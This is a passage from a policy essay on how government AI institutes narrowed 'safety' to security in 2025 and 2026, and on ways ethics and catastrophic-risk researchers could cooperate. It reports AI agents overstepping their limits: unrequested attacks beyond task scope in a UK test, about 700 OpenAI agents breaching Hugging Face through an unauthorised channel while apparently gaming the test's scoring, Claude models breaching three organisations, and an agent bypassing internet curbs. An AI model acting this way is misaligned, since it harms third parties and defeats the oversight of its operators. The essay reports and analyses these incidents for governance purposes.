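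Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the parliamentary committee that oversees his department. He warned that danger might come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and said the country must not ignore this. Loss of control therefore remained a concern after the name change. He wrote that bias was a matter for other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports "socio-technical solutions to bias and discrimination".

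So the minister used the language of the sociotechnical approach to explain why the country's main AI testing body would not study one of that approach's central subjects. This may not be co-optation, since the challenge was a real programme with its own projects. But moving a subject to another programme protects it only if that programme has enough money and staff. The government launched the challenge in October 2023 with up to £400,000, whereas the taskforce that became the institute began with £100 million.

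There is a reasonable argument for dividing the work. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) suggests that government agencies responsible for particular sectors will handle many effects of AI better. For example, a regulator that knows how banks lend is probably a better judge of a biased credit model than machine-learning engineers are. But the institute can test models before they are released, while an equality regulator that wants to know how a new model treats job applicants may have to wait until employers are using it.

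The institute has kept publishing on autonomy and control. In April 2025 its researchers released RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as obtaining computing power and passing identity checks. The best model they tested had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. However, the researchers did not think current models posed a credible threat of self-replication. In July the institute and several partners announced a £15 million fund for alignment research.

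More recently, it tested GPT-6 Astra before release, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model carried out an attack nobody had asked for on simulated targets outside the scope of its task, compared with 6.3% for an older model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The tests measured cyber behaviour in a simulation, but a model that exceeds its instructions is directly relevant to loss of control.

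The institute also still studies how people respond to AI. With researchers at Oxford, it found that AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters and raised nearly three times as much in donations as professional canvassers (Hackenburg et al., *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, 2026). The narrower remit excluded bias, but it did not confine the institute to testing models in isolation.

### The United States removes "fairness" and "safety" together

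In March 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the American AI Safety Institute, sent new instructions to its outside research partners. According to a *Wired* report reprinted by EMEA Tribune as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, the instructions no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills NIST expected. They also left out tools for tracing where content came from and for labelling synthetic content. NIST instead asked partners to prioritise "reducing ideological bias".

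In this case the ethics vocabulary did not go first, because the same edit also removed "safety". The new instructions are the best evidence for the 2024 warning about "woke AI", which said that catastrophic-risk researchers can lose political support by sharing a label with ethics research. They don't prove it, because the new administration might have disliked the word "safety" anyway. Vice President JD Vance had told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about opportunity, and his complaint about safety was that it slowed companies down.

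In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes CAISI's new assignment to study "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, as well as foreign influence exerted through rival countries' AI. CAISI also had to guard against "burdensome" regulation by foreign governments. NIST (2025) explained that it would be the government's main contact for companies that want their systems tested.

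The word "demonstrable" could be a problem for research on loss of control. A laboratory can demonstrate that a model helps someone write malicious code, but not that humans will permanently lose control of a future model. An official who took the word literally could therefore turn down most research in the field.

Opinions differ on how much changed. Writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carvao (2025) saw a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. The government's later plans partly support both views. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI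 risk, but also called for a research programme on AI control and on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside models. Both ethics and catastrophic-risk research had lost their official names, but only catastrophic-risk research kept part of its agenda.

In May 2026, NIST also removed "safety" from the name of its consortium of outside organisations. The consortium now focuses on measurement, innovation and adoption, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026).

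### How sociotechnical research reaches officials

Oduro, Marwick and colleagues (2025) argue in *Troubling translation* that sociotechnical research becomes part of AI governance mainly through meaningful relationships between researchers and policymakers. Researchers who want governments to use their work are often told to translate it into language that policymakers understand. The paper uses two case studies to argue that this advice overlooks how complicated policymaking is, and that clear summaries are not enough.

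This helps explain why a subject can disappear quickly. Suppose a researcher spends three years advising an official on how to investigate biased hiring software. She learns which documents the agency can demand from employers, and the official learns why an average error rate can hide how the software treats carers. If a new administration replaces the official, the researcher still has her paper, but nobody in the agency knows how to use it or feels obliged to call her. A formal test or a legal duty is harder to lose when officials change.

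Catastrophic-risk researchers also depend on relationships, but the overlap between their concerns and those of security agencies has given them some protection. An intelligence official who worries about foreign hackers has his own reason to ask whether an AI agent can escape its restrictions, but no comparable reason to ask about carers. In exchange, the security agencies also influence which questions about control get asked.

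### The second half of 2026

Loss of control became central to American policy again in 2026, though academics had not agreed to narrow the meaning of safety. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and further incidents followed. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor could in principle examine discrimination, but the reported terms mainly concern companies' control of their own systems.

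Two weeks earlier, according to Axios, Trump had said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. His administration had also removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute, but it was now negotiating about superintelligence with China, its main rival. The two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on further talks.

Events in Europe went less well for ethics research. Under changes to the European Union's AI law that took effect on 27 July, duties for high-risk systems, such as software used in hiring and credit decisions, won't apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The obligations for the most capable general-purpose models, which extend to loss of control, had already begun to apply in August 2025. But the same changes also banned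 AI-generated child sexual abuse material and AI-generated intimate imagery, so legislators will evidently still act quickly on present harms that are shocking enough and that few people defend.

In Britain, the pressure to widen the agenda again came from Parliament. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). This is so far only a recommendation, and the government's *Artificial intelligence update*, published a week earlier, did not list a bill on frontier AI. A comprehensive law could give people treated unfairly by an algorithm a public body with a duty to investigate, which they do not have under the institute's new remit. It would also recreate the institution that worries catastrophic-risk researchers, with one budget and a very long list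 of harms.

### What caused the changes?

The change of government best explains the American case. NIST rewrote its instructions within two months of Trump's return to office, and the new wording matched his party's statements about bias and censorship. Lutnick connected the two when he complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*.

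The explanation works less well for Britain. Labour had been in power for seven months when Kyle renamed the institute, and the party is not generally hostile to work on discrimination. Competition between states, or a wish to stay close to Washington, fits the timing better. Fortune (2025) noted that Kyle's language about growth closely resembled the American position in Paris. Two governments from opposite sides of politics moved towards security within months of each other, which suggests a shared outside pressure, though no published document shows that Washington asked for the British change.

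Industry lobbying is harder to assess. On the day Kyle dropped bias from the institute's work, he also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its models in public services. The timing looks bad. Anthropic had no obvious interest in weakening the institute's security work, since Amodei had complained that same week that governments were paying too little attention to security risks, but a developer might well welcome less official testing for bias. Nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic asked for this. Lobbyists seldom leave a public record, so the absence of one is weak evidence either way.

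Loss of control most likely regained attention because of the incidents of 2026, since the American position changed so soon after them. Another cause was that by September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were publicly calling for the industry to slow down, which made it politically easier for a president who disliked regulation to sign something.

That leaves a fairly small role for the sociotechnical framing itself. Loss of control was still covered in Seoul and in the 2025 scientific report, both of which had a wide scope, and it was dropped in New Delhi along with bias and human rights. Paris was the only case where it was dropped while social concerns were prominent. That is one case out of four, and there was also a new host and a new American government, so it can't establish that widening the subject was the cause.

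Framing probably had more influence over what officials cut once they had decided to cut something. Describing the British institute's purpose as security gave ministers a reason to keep work on weapons and rogue models and drop work on bias, without having to argue that discrimination was unimportant. The word "emerging" had a similar effect in the scientific report. Ethics subjects were cut first in both cases, and the European delay followed the same pattern, though in Paris loss of control was cut first. A subject was safest when a powerful group already wanted it for its own reasons, as security agencies wanted work on cyberattacks and summit hosts wanted work on skills and access.

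## Ways of working together that answer both worries

Few researchers can count on a security agency or a summit host to protect their subject, so those who cooperate need to choose the terms of cooperation carefully. The two fields could share a name, money, methods or political demands, and sharing one doesn't commit them to the others. For example, two laboratories can use the same test for deception without applying for the same grants, and two campaigns can demand the same law for different reasons.

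| Arrangement | What the fields share | Worry it reduces | Worry it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full merger | Name, money, methods and demands | Co-optation, slightly, because a developer can't easily play one field off against the other | Dilution, because everyone draws on one budget |
| Political coalition | Demands | Co-optation, because the pressure comes from outside the companies | Dilution, because legislators can grant the popular demands and stop there |
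| Cooperation on chosen problems | Some methods and a few demands | Dilution, because each field keeps its own name and money | Co-optation, if the joint projects are vague or a developer controls them |
| Separate fields | Nothing | Dilution of research budgets | Co-optation, because a developer can still borrow either field's language |

### One field under one name

Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, comes closest to proposing a full merger. She wants AI safety to become the newest branch of safety engineering, alongside aviation and drug regulation, with extinction as one topic among many. Her proposals include a confidential database of near misses, like the one pilots use, and "safety science courts", interdisciplinary bodies that would audit models and try to replicate claims about them. She expects ethicists, security specialists and engineers to join more readily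 if the field recognises their expertise. She also thinks measurable standards would make it harder for companies to comply in appearance only.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that fixes for today's systems won't scale to superintelligence. She replies that safety engineering has always been incremental, and that regulators developed today's strict aircraft rules by learning from decades of failures. This is a good reply for any danger that causes small accidents before large ones, but it is much weaker for a machine that behaves well until it can take over, the case that makes people worry about dilution. Measurable standards also have a drawback for both fields, because they leave out harms that are hard to measure, as OpenAI's release rules do.

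### Earlier attempts to redraw the line

In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) calls the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and thinks they are having the wrong argument. He wants both to join a "societalist" faction, which would develop AI to benefit society, against "intellectualists", who pursue it for its own sake. Societalists could encourage AI researchers to care about society, do technical work that makes any AI more beneficial, and campaign for better policy. They would still disagree about which harms to work on, but Baum regards that as normal politics.

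He adds that it will often help to emphasise near-term AI, because researchers and policymakers are more interested in it. That is probably sound advice for any single meeting, but if everyone follows it at every meeting, nobody will bring up loss of control.

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh gave each side a selfish reason to read the other's work. Policies and research habits established now could affect what happens when AI is far more capable, which matters to researchers on long-term risks. Researchers on present harms could use their forecasts and contingency planning.

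Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argued in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four questions: how advanced the AI system is, how far in the future its effects lie, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. The labels hide subjects that involve both current technology and distant consequences, such as the lasting effect of today's data collection on what people expect to keep private. They also cause pointless arguments. For example, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings with a survey in which experts doubted that superhuman AI would arrive soon, but Bostrom's argument didn't depend on it arriving soon.

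Prunkl and Whittlestone recommend that researchers state their assumptions openly. A joint fund could require this of every applicant, which would make it harder to relabel an old project as work on loss of control. The requirement wouldn't settle how much the fund should spend on each subject, because some of the disagreement is about values, such as whether to put the worst-off people alive today ahead of future generations.

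### A coalition against a common source of harm

The argument for a political coalition is that a few companies choose what to build and when to release it, while everyone else bears the risk. The same executives decide how much power to give their systems, whether those systems are crude text generators or close to superintelligence. People who fear biased hiring and people who fear extinction therefore have the same opponent. They could jointly demand legal liability for harmful outputs, tougher competition law, limits on computing power or, in the strongest version, a halt to the most advanced research.

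This works best for harms that depend on what the leading developers do next. It works less well for someone whose bank uses a ten-year-old credit model to reject her loan application, because a halt to frontier research would leave that model running. The allies might also want opposite things. A campaigner against concentrated power may want companies to release their models openly, while a campaigner against biological weapons may want the law to forbid open release.

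Distrusting the same companies wasn't enough to bring the two fields together in 2023. Bristow and colleagues recount how more than 30,000 people signed an open letter asking AI labs to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. Researchers who study present harms also distrusted these companies, but they criticised the letter because they thought it gave speculative risks too much attention.

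Transformer reports a newer version of the dispute. In March 2026, a rally against the AI race outside Anthropic's office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Alex McCoy, of the campaign group Humans First, thinks that concerns about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres would draw far more. He argues that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the organised groups that turn up will shape the result. The commentator Anton Leicht worries that a popular movement would drop existential risk from its agenda, and that demands such as a moratorium on data centres don't necessarily make good policy.

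Both worries could be justified. Existential risk comes last in polls of what worries people about AI, so its campaigners need allies, but for the same reason those allies are likely to give it up first in negotiations. A coalition could agree in advance to endorse only bills that address both current harms and existential risk. But its members would then have to withhold support from a good child-safety bill that didn't address loss of control, and few parents would stay in a coalition that required this. Dilution could also begin before any legislator gets involved, if a researcher stops talking about AI takeover because her new allies find it weird.

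### Agreeing on a measure without agreeing on the reasons

The pause letter might have won more support from ethics researchers if it had given fewer reasons. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recommend what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on an outcome but not on the theory behind it. One person may want to protect an endangered species because animals matter in themselves, another because God made them, and a third because tourists pay to see them. All three can vote for the same law, which works the same way whichever of them is right.

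Stix and Maas think the two communities could cooperate like this on selected AI policies without merging. Certification is one example, provided the certificate depends on named tests.

Independent audits would also suit such an agreement. For example, a law could require a regulator to appoint auditors for every large model before release and charge the developer $6 million, split equally between a team that studies discrimination and a team that studies loss of control. The discrimination team would have the model rank thousands of pairs of CVs that differ only in a career break, and ask recruiters how they would use the rankings. The control team would check whether the model stays within its permissions and lets its operators switch it off. Each team would publish its own report with a score out of 100, and the developer could release the model only if it got at least 70 from both.

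Ethics researchers and catastrophic-risk researchers can both support this law without accepting each other's forecasts. Ethics researchers can support it because applicants deserve fair treatment, and catastrophic-risk researchers can support it because someone outside the company would examine a dangerous model before its release.

The law has to set a separate minimum for each score. Suppose a model scores D = 95 on discrimination and C = 50 on control. It would fail if the law required D ≥ 70 and C ≥ 70, but it would pass if the law required only an average of 70, because (95 + 50) ÷ 2 = 72.5. Using an average would also encourage the developer to work on whichever score was easier to raise and neglect the other.

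Stix and Maas accept that agreements of this kind are brittle and only a stopgap, and that the parties may settle on principles too vague to achieve anything. Everyone would sign a principle such as "AI should be trustworthy", for example, but it would change nothing. The audit law is specific enough to avoid that problem, but it would still be brittle. If developers offered to accept the control audit in exchange for dropping the discrimination audit, catastrophic-risk groups would have little reason of their own to refuse. The British government made a similar cut to its AI institute's work in 2025. The two groups could promise to defend each other's half of the law, but each would be most tempted to break that promise when the other most needed it.

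### Cooperating on chosen problems

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend something similar for research. Their "critical bridging" could in principle mean linking the two communities, reconciling their world views or working on shared problems, but they argue only for working on shared problems. Researchers would debate their disagreements in a structured way, specify where ethics and safety risks interact, and design evaluations or standards together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest five opportunities:

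- Working out what evaluations can prove. Ethics researchers point out that testing a model's output doesn't measure its effect on people. Safety researchers have found that a tool meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true may only be detecting words like "not". Both are complaints about tests that don't measure what they claim to.
- Mapping conflicts between safeguards. Some methods of reducing toxic language, for example, have made models' predictions more biased against marginalised groups.
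- Studying the security and governance of open models together. Open release can make misuse easier, but closed models leave a few companies in control.
- Studying many AI systems at once, because systems that are safe individually may collude or all fail in the same way. Only six papers that engaged with or integrated the other field's concerns had touched on this.
- Bringing public oversight into the race between developers. Thirteen of the 38 safety papers that practise critical bridging discuss such oversight, but only one of the 21 ethics papers does.

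Their data give some reason to doubt that bridging protects against co-optation. In each group of papers that engage with or integrate the other field's concerns, 42% to 50% discuss discrimination and related harms, compared with 35% of disengaged papers. But only 18% to 25% offer ways to measure or reduce unfairness, compared with 30% of disengaged papers. The individual differences aren't statistically significant, and a paper about governance may not need a fairness metric. Still, people who write across the two fields seem more willing to mention bias than to work on it.

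Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh admit that confrontation or separation may be more useful where bridging "might dilute meaningful AI governance". Suppose campaigners want to ban software that claims to read job applicants' emotions. They join a committee with safety researchers and developers, which turns the ban into a standard for testing the software. Everyone has cooperated, and employers can go on using it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also leave out the influence of funding and lobbying, which matter a great deal for co-optation. (Kasirzadeh lists Google DeepMind among her affiliations.)

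Keeping the fields apart therefore has advantages. Researchers can pursue their own questions without being forced to combine them, and a political attack on one field is less likely to hit the other. This protection has practical value, since American officials removed "fairness" and "safety" from the same instructions in 2025. But researchers in separate fields waste time reinventing each other's methods, and both fields may neglect the problems they share.

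### Safeguards, and which ones people have tried

Separate budgets are the most direct protection against dilution. A joint fund with $10 million could reserve $3 million for each field and leave $4 million open to any project, including joint ones. Each reserved share would need its own reviewers, or applicants would soon learn to describe the same project differently for each share.

Reserving resources for a field has had mixed results. OpenAI promised computing power to its Superalignment team but later disbanded the team, so a reservation offers little protection if the company can cancel it. A separate budget can sustain work on a subject but still leave it very small. Britain has funded fairness and alignment through separate programmes, and the fairness programme was far smaller.

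Named thresholds for each harm could help with both worries, because they commit a developer to acting on a specific finding. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frontier frameworks include such thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks, but not for discrimination.

New York City has tried part of the idea. Since 2023 it has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish the results. The law sets no pass mark. Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* and found that only 18 had posted an audit. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so nobody could tell how many of the others were breaking it. Enforcing a threshold for discrimination would require a regulator who can inspect the tools.

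A right to publish dissent would mainly help against co-optation. Judges who disagree with a ruling can publish their own opinion alongside it, and members of a joint audit panel could do the same. A company couldn't then present an ethics researcher's membership of the panel as her approval. The interim *International Scientific Report* recorded where experts disagreed, but a summary gives dissenters less than the right to write their own account.

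A right to dissent inside companies would be most useful before a launch. If OpenAI had published its testers' doubts about the flattering version of ChatGPT, outsiders would have known what to look for. But managers might respond to such a right by asking fewer people for their opinion.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face during a test of their cyber abilities, and the incident shows what the two fields could gain from a joint investigation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the breach in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

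An analysis of model behaviour can explain why the agents did this. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. That resembles reward hacking. The incident is also a real example of a problem that arises when many AI systems interact, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found in only six papers. Testing each agent alone could have missed what hundreds of them would do together.

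The agents' motives don't explain why the company failed to stop them. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI, which was running the test, didn't work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. An analysis of the organisation would cover who had checked that the agents were isolated, who was watching them, and who could have stopped the test without asking permission. It would also cover what OpenAI owed Hugging Face, which had never agreed to take part.

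Some evidence suggests that the problem goes beyond one company. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Two companies with different models have now had similar accidents, so it makes sense to look at how the industry runs its tests.

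OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research all published reports on 26 August. The press mostly reported findings about the agents, such as how many took part, what they exchanged and their apparent goals. METR's title describes its report as an investigation of behaviour, and OpenAI called its own report technical. OpenAI announced its main organisational changes separately, including the pause in training and the plan to rewrite its safety framework. The public therefore has material for explanations based on the agents' behaviour and for explanations based on the organisation, but little that connects them.

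An investigator who connected the agents' behaviour with the staffing decisions might find that managers assumed the agents were isolated and assigned staff to check them individually, so nobody noticed hundreds acting together. This is only a guess at what happened, but it shows why the same report needs to cover both. Ethics researchers who study accountability have experience of tracing such decisions through an organisation, and safety researchers know how to read the agents' reasoning. They could investigate together without sharing a budget or agreeing about extinction risk.

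The investigators would need access to managers and staff as well as to the agents' records, and OpenAI would have to let them publish what they found. The question was still open in September, when another OpenAI agent got past its restrictions during a training run, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).
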